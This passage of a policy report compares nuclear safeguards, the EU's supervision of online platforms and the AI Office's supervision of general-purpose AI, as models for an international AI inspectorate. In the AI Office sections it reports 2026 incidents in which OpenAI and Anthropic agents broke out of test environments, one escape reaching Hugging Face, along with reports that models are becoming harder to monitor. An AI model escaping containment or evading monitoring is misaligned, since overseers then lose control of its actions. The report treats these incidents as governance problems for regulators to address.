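An unbroken record, which the IAEA calls "continuity of knowledge", lets inspectors rely on an earlier measurement without repeating it. If a camera has been off for a month, they may have to count everything in the room again, and they can do that only if the material is still there.

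### Iran withdraws cooperation

Iran first gave up the voluntary part of the system, the additional protocol. It had signed the protocol in 2003 and applied it provisionally without ratifying it, but stopped doing so in February 2021. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), inspectors have since had no access under the protocol to any location in Iran and can no longer monitor the workshops that make and test centrifuges. Iran also stopped following a rule that it must report a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. Under the older version of the rule, it had to provide the design only about six months before nuclear material arrived. The IAEA regards Iran as still bound by the newer version.

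Inspections of declared plants continued under the basic agreement and still produced useful figures. The IAEA estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it.

That was the day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and later withdrew its staff for safety, so the first interruption was not Iran's decision. Iran's president then signed a law on 2 July suspending cooperation. In September, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, but Iran ended that agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed a resolution asking for reports on its uranium. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026.

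Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Seventeen months later, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) attributes this to a confidential IAEA report from 13 November.

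Satellite images have been a limited substitute for inspections in Iran. In early 2026 they showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. The IAEA asked to inspect the tunnels because of this traffic, but Iran refused, citing the attacks. The images could not show what the vehicles were carrying, and by June 2026 the IAEA could not state the current size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile.

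Iran and the IAEA disagree about what the law requires. The IAEA holds that Iran cannot suspend the agreement under any circumstances, and INFCIRC/153 supports this, because such an agreement stays in force for as long as the state belongs to the NPT. The text allows for unusual circumstances that restrict access, but it then requires both sides to arrange promptly how inspectors can still do their work. In October 2026 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that Iran was legally obliged to grant access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

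Iran replies that it cannot discuss inspections while the US president threatens more attacks on its nuclear facilities. It is also worried about leaks, particularly since the United States offered up to $20 million for information on its programme (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it*, 2026). Its ambassador argued that blaming Iran for the disruption reverses cause and effect, according to the state broadcaster Press TV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). At the Board's November meeting, four Western governments, including the United States, accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed sites*, 2026). Iran has let inspectors back into its undamaged power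 station at Bushehr, and says it will resume full safeguards when conditions permit.

The IAEA kept its legal right of access in Iran but lost most of its practical ability to use it. The war makes Iran a poor guide to how an ordinary government would behave if it merely grew tired of inspectors. On 12 June 2025, before the bombing began, the Board had found that the IAEA could not verify that Iran had diverted no material, and it needed no further cooperation from Iran to make that finding. Private ownership of the plants would hardly have helped, since a government that can turn away inspectors can also order a company to stop sending them data.

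### Which tools could carry over to AI

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. Krawec considers how technically complex each tool would be, whether it would need several countries to cooperate, who would want it and how soon it could start, and discusses three of the tools at length.

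The IAEA's database of open sources is the only tool rated highly feasible. Software collects news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day and tags them by country and facility, and analysts check the tags. Independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without anyone's consent, covering model releases, patents and chip shipments. Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. States already send the IAEA more trade data than they have to, and AI firms already publish system cards, which describe their models' abilities and risks. The firms could add incident reports or summaries of computing use. The last tool, an itemised inventory, gets a low rating. The AI version would be a confidential list of the chips and other hardware in a data centre, and an international body would need the power to demand it.

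These ratings measure how easy a tool would be to set up and are a poor guide to how much cheating it would catch. The easiest tool, a database of published material, would probably reveal the least because it can't show what an unreleased model can do. The inventory would give an inspectorate more information, but it requires authority that states have not yet granted.

Krawec's most persuasive recommendation is to use overlapping sources of information. The IAEA compares what a state reports with what its own inspectors find and what it learns elsewhere, so several checks could expose a false statement. For AI, Krawec suggests open sources, voluntary disclosures and third-party checks such as inspections or monitoring of computing use. The disclosures would come from firms, whereas the corresponding nuclear reports come from states. In effect, this moves one part of the IAEA's method from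 verification through governments towards direct access.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that firms report large training runs and data-centre use to national regulators, and that an International AI Agency monitor the national systems. Auditors could send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answered late might be busy with an unreported run, though the auditor would learn nothing about the content of its work. Inspections of the data centre should match the usage reports, much as the IAEA's measurements should match a nuclear facility's records.

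Chips suit this kind of accounting fairly well. An inspectorate could add deliveries to a firm's existing stock, subtract the chips it had retired or sold, and count those that should remain. Belfield points out that very few companies supply the most advanced chips, which should make deliveries easier to trace. But his scheme assumes that the most capable models will keep needing huge concentrations of computing power, and he accepts that it would be much less attractive if they did not.

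Counting chips also doesn't show what they were used for last month. Uranium leaves particles, but a chip looks the same after a forbidden training run as after a permitted one. An AI inspectorate would therefore depend more than the IAEA does on records made at the time. For the 60-day run described earlier, the firm could report to a mailbox each day which chips were working on what, and inspectors could arrive unannounced to compare the latest entries with the machines. The digital fingerprints that Harack and colleagues propose would serve much the same purpose automatically.

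The precedent also has a gap, because the NPT does not require its five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, to accept the comprehensive safeguards that apply to countries without nuclear weapons. The five admit the IAEA only to facilities they have offered for inspection. The US and Chinese governments have long experience of IAEA inspections, but neither has ever had to accept the full system.

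## How the European Commission supervises very large online platforms

The European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union, can fine companies, which neither the OPCW nor the IAEA can do. It has fined three online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act since December 2025. This is direct supervision, in which a body above the states holds legal powers over named firms and uses them without a national decision, and platforms owe their duties directly to the Commission.

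Nuclear operators in the EU have worked under such a system for decades. The Euratom Treaty of 1957 requires them to account for their nuclear material to the Commission, which passes the figures on to the IAEA. Commission inspectors can enter the plants, and if an operator refuses, the Commission can seek an order from the president of the EU's Court of Justice. Penalties go as far as putting a company under outside management for up to four months, as the Commission did to a German fuel manufacturer in 1990. Euratom's inspections exclude material meant for defence, so France could keep its weapons programme free from them. Even so, European governments accepted direct supervision of firms in a field close to national security.

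### Which firms the Commission supervises

The Digital Services Act, which the EU adopted in 2022, sets rules for online services such as marketplaces, social networks and search engines. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or 10% of the population (Peers, 2026). The Commission designates each of these services by name, and the stricter rules take effect four months after it notifies the firm. It designated the first 19 in April 2023 (European Commission, *Digital Services Act*, 2023). The act covers services offered to people in the EU wherever the provider is based, according to a summary by the European Parliament.

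Firms count their own users, so a firm near the threshold has a reason to undercount. If a firm reports nothing, the Commission can designate it using other information, after giving it ten working days to respond. A service that stays below the threshold for a year loses its designation, as the adult site Stripchat did in May 2025. An AI inspectorate that used a computing threshold would need similar rules, because it too would depend on firms to report how much computing they use.

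Under the text published by the Council of the EU, the Commission shares supervision with a regulator in each member state. The regulator in the country where a firm has its EU headquarters supervises the smaller services. Only the Commission can enforce the extra duties placed on the largest services. These include assessing each year the risks the service creates, reducing those risks and paying for an independent audit. Either the Commission or the national regulator can enforce the largest services' remaining duties, such as handling users' complaints properly, but the national regulator can no longer act on a suspected breach once the Commission opens proceedings over it.

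The largest platforms must send their risk assessments and audit reports to both the Commission and the national regulator, so neither depends on the other to pass them on. A treaty could likewise require the firm in the 60-day training run described earlier to notify the inspectorate and its home state at the same time. The act also requires the EU's national regulators to be completely independent and forbids them to take instructions from any other public body, whereas the authorities that deal with the OPCW can be units of a ministry.

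### What the Commission can demand

Unlike the OPCW's staff, the Commission can investigate a suspicion on its own initiative, even before it opens a formal case. It usually starts by asking for information. It can ask the platform or any other business that may know about the suspected breach, and it can insist on documents wherever the firm stores them. If it makes the request by formal decision, the firm must answer. National regulators get a copy of the request afterwards.

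Commission officials can also interview anyone who agrees to talk. They can inspect a firm without its agreement, which includes entering its premises, copying records, sealing rooms, questioning staff and demanding an explanation of how its computer systems and algorithms work. The Commission must consult the national regulator before ordering an inspection but does not need the regulator's approval. An inspection is therefore at the third step of the four-step scale used earlier, and a request for information is at the fourth.

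The Commission can also monitor a platform over time. It can order access to databases and algorithms, require the firm to explain how it designed and tested them, and appoint outside experts to help. It can order the firm to preserve documents, as it did with TikTok over the Romanian elections on 5 December 2024, 12 days before it opened formal proceedings. This power would be particularly useful to an AI inspectorate, since a developer could otherwise delete its training logs while states argued about access to them.

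If a platform breaks the rules, the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also fine a platform up to 1% for giving false answers or refusing to admit inspectors, and add up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the firm fails to comply. For a company with an annual turnover of €100 billion, the maximums are €6 billion, €1 billion and nearly €14 million a day. The platforms also fund their own supervision through an annual fee, which the act caps at 0.05% of worldwide net income.

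### Why the EU centralised these powers

The act's preamble justifies the Commission's role mainly by the size of the platforms. A failure by one of them can harm people in many countries and may be hard to detect, so the EU wanted to build expertise in one place. The preamble says the regulator in the firm's own country may be better suited to handle individual breaches with no cross-border effects.

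The EU's experience with data protection was an important part of the background to centralising supervision, although the preamble does not cite it as a reason. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, the regulator in the country where a firm has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. Many American technology companies have theirs in Ireland, so complaints about them from across the EU depended on the Irish regulator, which other regulators and campaigners accused of being slow and lenient.

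The Irish regulator opened an inquiry into the messaging service WhatsApp in December 2018 and proposed a fine of between €30 million and €50 million two years later. Other national regulators objected, and the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, told the Irish regulator to reconsider the amount. The Irish regulator fined WhatsApp €225 million in September 2021, almost 33 months after the inquiry began.

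The same arrangement would have put most of the largest platforms under one regulator again. The European Commission's enforcement log, updated to 6 November 2026, lists 28 services under its supervision, and 17 of them are established in Ireland.

Ireland's later record complicates the argument for centralising. In May 2023 its regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States, more than the Commission's three fines under the Digital Services Act combined. The regulator had not wanted to impose a fine, but the European Data Protection Board required it. A system that works through national authorities can therefore be severe, at least if the other members can overrule an authority that is too lenient. The OPCW's members have no comparable power over how a national authority treats a company.

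### The record so far

The Commission has opened formal proceedings over 13 services, including Stripchat, and has fined the owners of three. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly over blue checkmarks that it considered deceptive. In 2026, it fined the online marketplaces Temu €200 million and AliExpress €550 million for doing too little about illegal products (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*). The AliExpress fine was the largest under the act at the time, and the company called it disproportionate.

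Several other cases ended in commitments, which are promises that the Commission makes legally binding.

| Case | Proceedings opened | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, a rewards feature | 22 April 2024 | Commitments, 5 August 2024 | 3½ months |
| Temu, illegal products | 31 October 2024 | €200 million fine, 28 May 2026 | 19 months |
| TikTok, advertising records | 19 February 2024 | Commitments, 5 December 2025 | 21½ months |
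| X, deceptive design and transparency | 18 December 2023 | €120 million fine, 5 December 2025 | 23½ months |
| AliExpress, illegal products | 14 March 2024 | €550 million fine, 20 July 2026 | 28 months |
| Meta, reporting of illegal content | 30 April 2024 | Commitments, November 2026 | 31 months |

EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026) gives the date of the last outcome. AliExpress also gave commitments on part of its case in June 2025, 15 months after the case opened.

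The three fines took between 19 and 28 months, compared with almost 33 for WhatsApp in Ireland. That is somewhat faster, but the cases are few and concern different laws, so the comparison can't show how much time centralisation saved. Even the quickest of the three took more than nine times as long as the 60-day training run. Before deciding, the Commission must send the firm its preliminary findings, let it see the case file and give it at least 14 days to reply. The Commission must also hear the views of a board of national regulators. An inspectorate with direct access would probably need similar steps if its penalties had to survive an appeal.

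The rewards case went much faster because the Commission threatened emergency measures. On the day it opened proceedings, it told TikTok that it intended to impose them, and TikTok suspended the feature within two days. Firms may comply quickly when the supervisor asks them to switch off one new product. The case on Meta's handling of scam advertisements, which affects a larger part of its business, has taken far longer. On 3 December 2026, 31 months after opening the proceedings, the Commission had only reached preliminary findings.

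That case does show the value of receiving reports directly. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) states that the risk from scam advertisements had stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual risk assessments. The Commission could use Meta's own reports as evidence that its precautions were not working. Meta can still contest the findings.

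A case can continue after a fine, because the firm may also have to submit a plan to correct the violation. The Commission accepted X's plan seven months after fining the company, and Temu's five months after its fine.

Firms have challenged the Commission at almost every stage. By September 2024, five platforms had gone to court over their designation (Cullen International, 2024). The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, rejected challenges from the fashion retailer Zalando and Amazon in 2025. That year it also annulled the supervisory fees that the Commission had set for Meta and TikTok, because the Commission had set out the calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act. X has asked the same court to annul its fine. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reported that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X in that case. The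 Commission replied that it was ready to defend the fine and that making laws to protect its citizens was the EU's "sovereign right".

### Where the Commission still needs national authorities

The Commission has no police, so if a firm blocks an inspection, the member state where the premises are must help, by force if its law allows. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the national regulator applies for it. The judge may check that the Commission's order is genuine and that the use of force is neither arbitrary nor excessive, and may ask why the Commission suspects the firm. But the judge cannot question whether the inspection is necessary or demand the Commission's file. Only the EU's courts can decide whether the order was lawful.

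Under this arrangement, the Commission decides whether to inspect and local police provide any force needed, but their government cannot veto the inspection. As far as the public record shows, the arrangement has not been tested on platforms. The enforcement log, which covers the main steps in each case, mentions no inspection of premises. The Commission has built its cases from written requests, access to data and published material, so the record is better evidence for direct questioning than for direct entry.

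The Commission cannot shut a service down by itself. Once it has exhausted its other powers, it can ask the regulator in the country where the firm is established to go to a national court. The court can restrict access for four weeks at a time, but only if a continuing breach causes serious harm and involves a crime that threatens people's lives or safety.

### What a global inspectorate would lack

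The EU's member states gave standing consent on a scale that is hard to imagine worldwide. The Digital Services Act applies directly in every member state, and because the EU passes such laws by majority vote, it would bind even a government that had voted against it. A treaty creating an AI inspectorate could also include standing consent to inspections, but it would bind only the states that chose to join. A state that leaves the EU, as Britain did, loses its place in the single market. Leaving an AI treaty might have few consequences unless the other members imposed them.

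Courts would be the next difficulty. The EU's courts can cancel, reduce or increase a platform's fine, and national courts must not contradict the Commission's decisions. This protects firms from an overbearing supervisor and makes its decisions enforceable. No world court does this for companies, and the International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states. A treaty could set up a tribunal where AI firms could appeal, but collecting the fines would still require national courts, including those in the firm's home state.

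The Commission's leverage over foreign companies comes from the European market. The United States never consented to the Commission's supervision of X or Meta, nor did China consent to its supervision of AliExpress, but these companies have offices and revenue in the EU and want to keep their European customers. An international inspectorate would have no market of its own. Its member countries could agree to bar the products of firms that refused inspection, but the pressure on those firms would then depend on which countries had joined.

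Even the Commission's powers are weaker outside the EU. It can demand records that a platform stores in California and fine the platform for refusing, but no member state's police can force entry to a building there. In the example of the 60-day run, a body with the Commission's powers could get the firm's training logs if the firm sold its products in member states, but it could not enter the data centre unless state B was also a member.

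In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT, with 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, as a very large online search engine. Its owner, OpenAI, will therefore have to assess the service's risks and report on them to the Commission. These duties apply to the service that people use, while the EU's AI Act covers the model behind it. A model that a developer keeps for its own use has no public users, so it would never reach the 45-million-user threshold, however dangerous it was.

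## How the EU AI Office supervises general-purpose AI providers

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers general-purpose AI providers, the firms that place broadly capable models, such as those behind ChatGPT, on the EU market. Under Article 88, only the European Commission can enforce the rules on these models, and it does so through its AI Office. Providers have had duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. For models released before August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

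### What providers send to the Commission

Every provider must keep technical documentation on how it built its model and provide this documentation to the AI Office on request. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers have further duties if their model poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could cause large-scale harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping human control. They must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

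The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second performs about 2 × 10²¹ of them in 60 days, so the 60-day run in the earlier example would cross the threshold with about 4,800 such chips. The firm must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan the size of a large run in advance, so the notice could arrive during training.

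Providers submit their notifications and incident reports directly to the European Commission through a secure online platform, rather than through national governments. Providers that have signed a voluntary code of practice also send the Commission a safety framework, which explains how they manage risks, and a report on each model. Most of the relevant providers have signed the code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

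Direct reporting prevents a government from influencing a firm's declaration, but the firm still controls what it declares. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations, including figures for computing use and safety test results.

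The AI Office has some sources besides the firms' management. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure tool through which people working with a provider can report violations, and a separate channel for companies that build products on its models. An employee in San Francisco who thinks a safety report is false can therefore tell the AI Office without first persuading an official in Washington. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can also alert the AI Office to a risk.

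### What the Commission can do

The table applies the six tasks of verification set out earlier to the act's rules on models.

| Task | Under the AI Act's rules on models |
|---|---|
| Receiving declarations | The provider files them with the AI Office |
| Asking questions | The Commission writes to the provider |
| Entering premises | The articles on models give no such power |
| Testing models | The Commission or its experts run the tests, after the AI Office has consulted the member states |
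| Reaching findings | The Commission judges the provider's conduct |
| Imposing penalties | The Commission fines the provider |

Under Article 91 of the act, the Commission can ask a provider for the documents it must keep and for anything else the Commission needs to judge compliance. The request must set a deadline and mention the fines for false or incomplete answers. Article 91 covers only the provider, while the equivalent power in the Digital Services Act lets the Commission question any business that may know about a breach. In the 60-day run, the Commission could ask the firm from state A how many chips it had used, but could not use Article 91 to check the answer with the owner of the data centre in state B.

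Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if the provider's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Office must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states, but does not need the Board's approval. The Commission can also appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, the procedural rules that the Commission adopted in July 2026, this access can include the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its source code and the machines that host it. The Commission can ask for everything that the provider's own employees can access. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record the tests. This seems sensible, because a provider that saw the test questions could train its next model to pass them.

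If the Commission finds a problem, Article 93 lets it request corrective measures, up to withdrawing or recalling the model. It can also make a provider's promises binding, as it has done with online platforms. If the danger is urgent and there appears to be a breach, the July rules let it act before opening a formal case, including by keeping a model off the market.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). A firm with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. The €15 million ceiling applies only to firms with a turnover below €500 million. The 3% rate is half the maximum under the Digital Services Act. A provider can be fined for withholding information or access even if its model is safe. Providers have at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary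 findings.

The missing power of entry matters less than it seems to, because a 2026 amendment to the act lets the AI Office inspect business premises when it supervises AI systems, the products that firms build on top of models. Under Article 75a, officials can enter premises in the EU with much the same powers as under the Digital Services Act. They must inform the national authority beforehand, and if the firm resists, that authority must help, calling in the police where appropriate. The AI Office could use this power against a developer whose product runs on its own model, as ChatGPT does. It may use what it finds for any purpose under the act, which seems to include enforcing the rules on models.

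### What national regulators still do

Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, calls the division of labour between national regulators and the AI Office a "hybrid enforcement model". National regulators supervise most AI systems, including a hospital's diagnostic tool or a recruiter's screening software that runs on another company's model. The AI Office supervises a system if the same company made the system and its underlying model, or if the system is part of a very large platform or search engine. Even then, national regulators still supervise some systems in sensitive areas, such as those provided by police and border authorities.

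Under Article 75, a national regulator can ask the AI Office for information about a model if it needs the information for an investigation and can't get it from the provider. The AI Office must respond within 30 days with whatever information it considers relevant. In chemical weapons verification, by contrast, the inspectorate learns about a firm from a government.

One risk of this arrangement is that the central body decides what is relevant. Governments that gave an AI inspectorate direct access would probably want a similar right to be told what it had learned, with a deadline. The act also lets a national regulator ask the AI Office to act against a system the Office supervises. The Office has up to four months to decide whether to act, and must give reasons if it declines.

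### Questions to AI firms since August 2026

The Commission sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers in the EU, so he had some first-hand knowledge of how the AI Office dealt with them. The Commission announced the requests two days later. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week.

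A spokesman said more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests, as Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Most of the questions to this larger group seem to have concerned copyright and training data. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they prevented people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored a model's use after release. Virkkunen did not name them. She said the Commission had left out some providers because it had already been in close contact with them for months.

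These requests were a fairly mild first step. Each was titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, if a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company then risks a fine.

The October questions were more pointed. The Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about that summer's break-ins by their agents, dpa-AFX reported on 9 October in *KI-Angriffe* (2026). According to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient. The AI Office asked, among other things, whether the firms ran their models in environments that the models could not escape.

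In November the Commission went back to both companies and asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed, according to a report from the news outlet Rapporteur that Uuk relays. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The Commission was still trying to establish the number of incidents three months after gaining its powers, even though providers had a legal duty to report serious ones.

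Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Of its main powers, the Commission has visibly used only Article 91 on OpenAI and Anthropic. Still, it sent questions to both American firms and received answers without going through the US government or any EU member state.

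### Claude Mythos and the difference a legal right makes

Before August, the Commission depended on developers' goodwill. In April 2026 it began seeking access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose ability to carry out cyberattacks had alarmed governments. Anthropic did not have to provide access, and meetings with the Commission did not lead to it. OpenAI, meanwhile, offered the Commission one of its own models. According to TechStory (2026), the Commission confirmed on 11 May that it was talking to both companies.

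Anthropic offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but a US export directive in June complicated the offer. Agence Europe reports that Virkkunen, when asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce the rules on advanced models, said that access would become mandatory, where necessary, from August.

The Commission now has a strong legal right to access models, but that right alone doesn't produce test results. Qualified people must also be able to run the tests they want on the right version of the model, with enough time and computing power. Britain's AI Security Institute evaluates models even though the country has no dedicated AI law.

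Voluntary access is also less secure than a legal right to access, because the firm chooses the model and the conditions and can change its mind. In the spring of 2026, whether the Commission could examine the model that worried it most depended on one company's decision, and a competitor's offer was no substitute. The legal right should matter most in such cases. It may also make voluntary offers more generous, because firms know a formal demand could follow.

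### Who would run the tests

The AI Office is small for the job. About 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety when Virkkunen answered a question about its capacity. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people a few days before the enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The two groups probably include many of the same people.

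Thirty-six evaluators would be roughly one for each company that received a request in August, though the AI Office can concentrate them on the few that build the most capable models. Testing one such model properly can still require separate work on biology, hacking and loss of control, and developers release new versions every few months. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that a report by Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter, recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. That would be four times the number who worked on safety in 2026.

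Outside experts could fill part of the gap. The scientific panel's members are mostly academics with other jobs, and the Commission can also hire specialists for a particular evaluation. It must consider any contracts they have had with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months when judging their independence. The rule is reasonable, but it probably excludes some of the best candidates, because people who know how to test these models have often worked for the companies that make them.

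The evaluators also need a place to test the model. If the Commission copied a model's weights to Brussels, it would need a facility secure enough to protect them from foreign intelligence services. Testing on the provider's machines avoids that problem, but the provider then controls the environment. If an official orders logging switched off, they may have no easy way to confirm that it is off. The July rules allow either approach. They also let the Commission set a minimum connection speed, so a provider can't comply by offering access too slow for proper tests.

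Direct powers are useful even without enough staff. A written request takes the AI Office little effort, and the threat of a fine gives the firm a reason to answer truthfully. A small team can also examine one model closely, leaving other firms unsure whose will be next. But a small office can't check most of what it receives. An international inspectorate with the same powers and 36 evaluators would rely heavily on firms' own accounts, much as the OPCW relies on governments' declarations.

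### Models trained abroad and models that never go on sale

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It also applies wherever the model was trained, although Commission officials cannot enter a data centre outside the EU, just as they cannot enter a platform's offices there. If the firm in the 60-day example did not offer its model in the EU, the duties would not apply to that model.

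A model that stays inside the firm is harder for the AI Office to supervise. The act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The preamble adds that the rules should not apply when a firm uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer might run its most capable model for months to write code and design its successor. It is debatable whether that work is "essential" to the products the developer sells, and the developer would have an incentive to argue that it isn't.

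The act applies to some models before they go on sale, mainly those that a firm intends to sell, so the line is less sharp than the definition suggests. A provider must notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can happen well before release, and the July rules allow the Commission to stop a model from reaching the market.

Whether the AI Act covers testing has become a practical dispute since the incidents of summer 2026, which happened during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays both sides from Euronews. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the act clearly does not apply to development and testing, and that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping from tests. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing, but said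 that they apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Scannell's reading fits the wording better if the model was a prototype. It is weaker if the escaped model was already on sale in Europe, because the provider then had a continuing duty to assess and reduce the model's risks, and a test that goes wrong is evidence of how well it met that duty. According to Stan, one of the two OpenAI models involved was Sol, the company's flagship at the time. Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission may take a related approach and treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The EU's courts may eventually have to decide.

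Even if the Commission wins that argument, its authority would begin only once a model had escaped. An agreement meant to prevent dangerous training runs would have to cover models before then, including those that a firm never intends to sell. It could do this by imposing duties on any training run above a certain amount of computing power, whatever the firm planned to do with the model. The AI Act already uses such a threshold to decide which models need the most supervision, but only among models that fall under the act.

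## Whether an inspectorate can act without the home state's consent

An international inspectorate would start without the EU's market or the powers that member states have given the European Commission. The United States and China have not agreed to foreign inspections of their AI firms, and a common argument is that, because states are sovereign, an inspectorate could only ever gain access to those firms through their governments.

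### The argument from consent

Set out in steps, the argument looks like this:

1. A treaty binds the states that join it, and companies can't join.
2. No outside body may use official powers in a country, such as searching a building or compelling an answer, unless the state agrees.
3. An inspectorate that checks AI firms would have to use such powers.
4. It therefore needs the agreement of the states where the firms operate.

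An international inspectorate seems to need the home state's consent to exercise official powers there. In the 1927 Lotus case, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory unless some rule permits it. International organisations get their powers from states, so they are in no better position. EU law does place duties directly on companies, but only because the member states agreed to that.

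States give the IAEA standing consent that covers more than one inspection, so the argument does not show that a government must approve each visit or pass on each document.

A government could reply that standing consent is riskier for AI than for uranium, because nobody knows what inspectors will want to see in five years. That uncertainty is a reason to define inspectors' powers narrowly and let members leave, rather than to decide every case separately. The NPT, for instance, allows a state to withdraw on three months' notice.

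An inspectorate can also gain access to a firm without using official powers on the territory of the firm's home state. Other countries can make inspection a condition of selling to their citizens, or the firm can invite inspectors in.

### Pressure through the market

The EU already uses its market in this way. The US government cannot veto the European Commission's questions to American AI firms, but it can penalize the EU for asking them, as it has tried to do over the EU's other digital laws.

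After the Commission fined X in December 2025, the US Trade Representative threatened "fees or restrictions on foreign services". The threat also referred to other EU fines and directives, according to TechInformed. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* lists some of the European companies the office named, including SAP, DHL and the AI developer Mistral. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reported that the Trade Representative promised similar treatment for other countries that adopted "an EU-style strategy".

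Later that December the United States barred five Europeans from entering the country (Nolan, 2025, *Trump administration bars 5 prominent Europeans from the U.S*). They were Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner for digital policy, and four leaders of organisations that monitor online hate and disinformation. The State Department said it could add names if other foreigners "do not reverse course", according to TechRepublic's *US Imposes Visa Bans on Five Europeans*. The European Commission condemned the bans and said it would defend its right to regulate, ABA Journal reported. The United States could also bar an international inspectorate's staff, who would need visas to visit American firms.

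In July 2026, after a billion-dollar EU fine on Google, the Trump administration turned to Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the president impose tariffs and other sanctions on countries whose trade practices the US government finds unjustifiable, unreasonable or discriminatory (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). ITIF (2026), a think tank that supported the move, argued that the EU had set the thresholds in its Digital Markets Act, a competition law for big platforms, to catch mostly American firms. An AI inspectorate would face this complaint whatever threshold it chose, because American and Chinese firms build most of the leading models.

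The Commission still sent its first questions to AI firms a month after the Section 301 announcement. But the EU negotiates on trade as a bloc of 27 countries. The members of an AI treaty might have no common trade policy, and Washington could put pressure on them one at a time. An inspectorate can therefore use market leverage without the home state's consent only if its members can withstand that state's pressure.

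### Inspectors as a firm's guests

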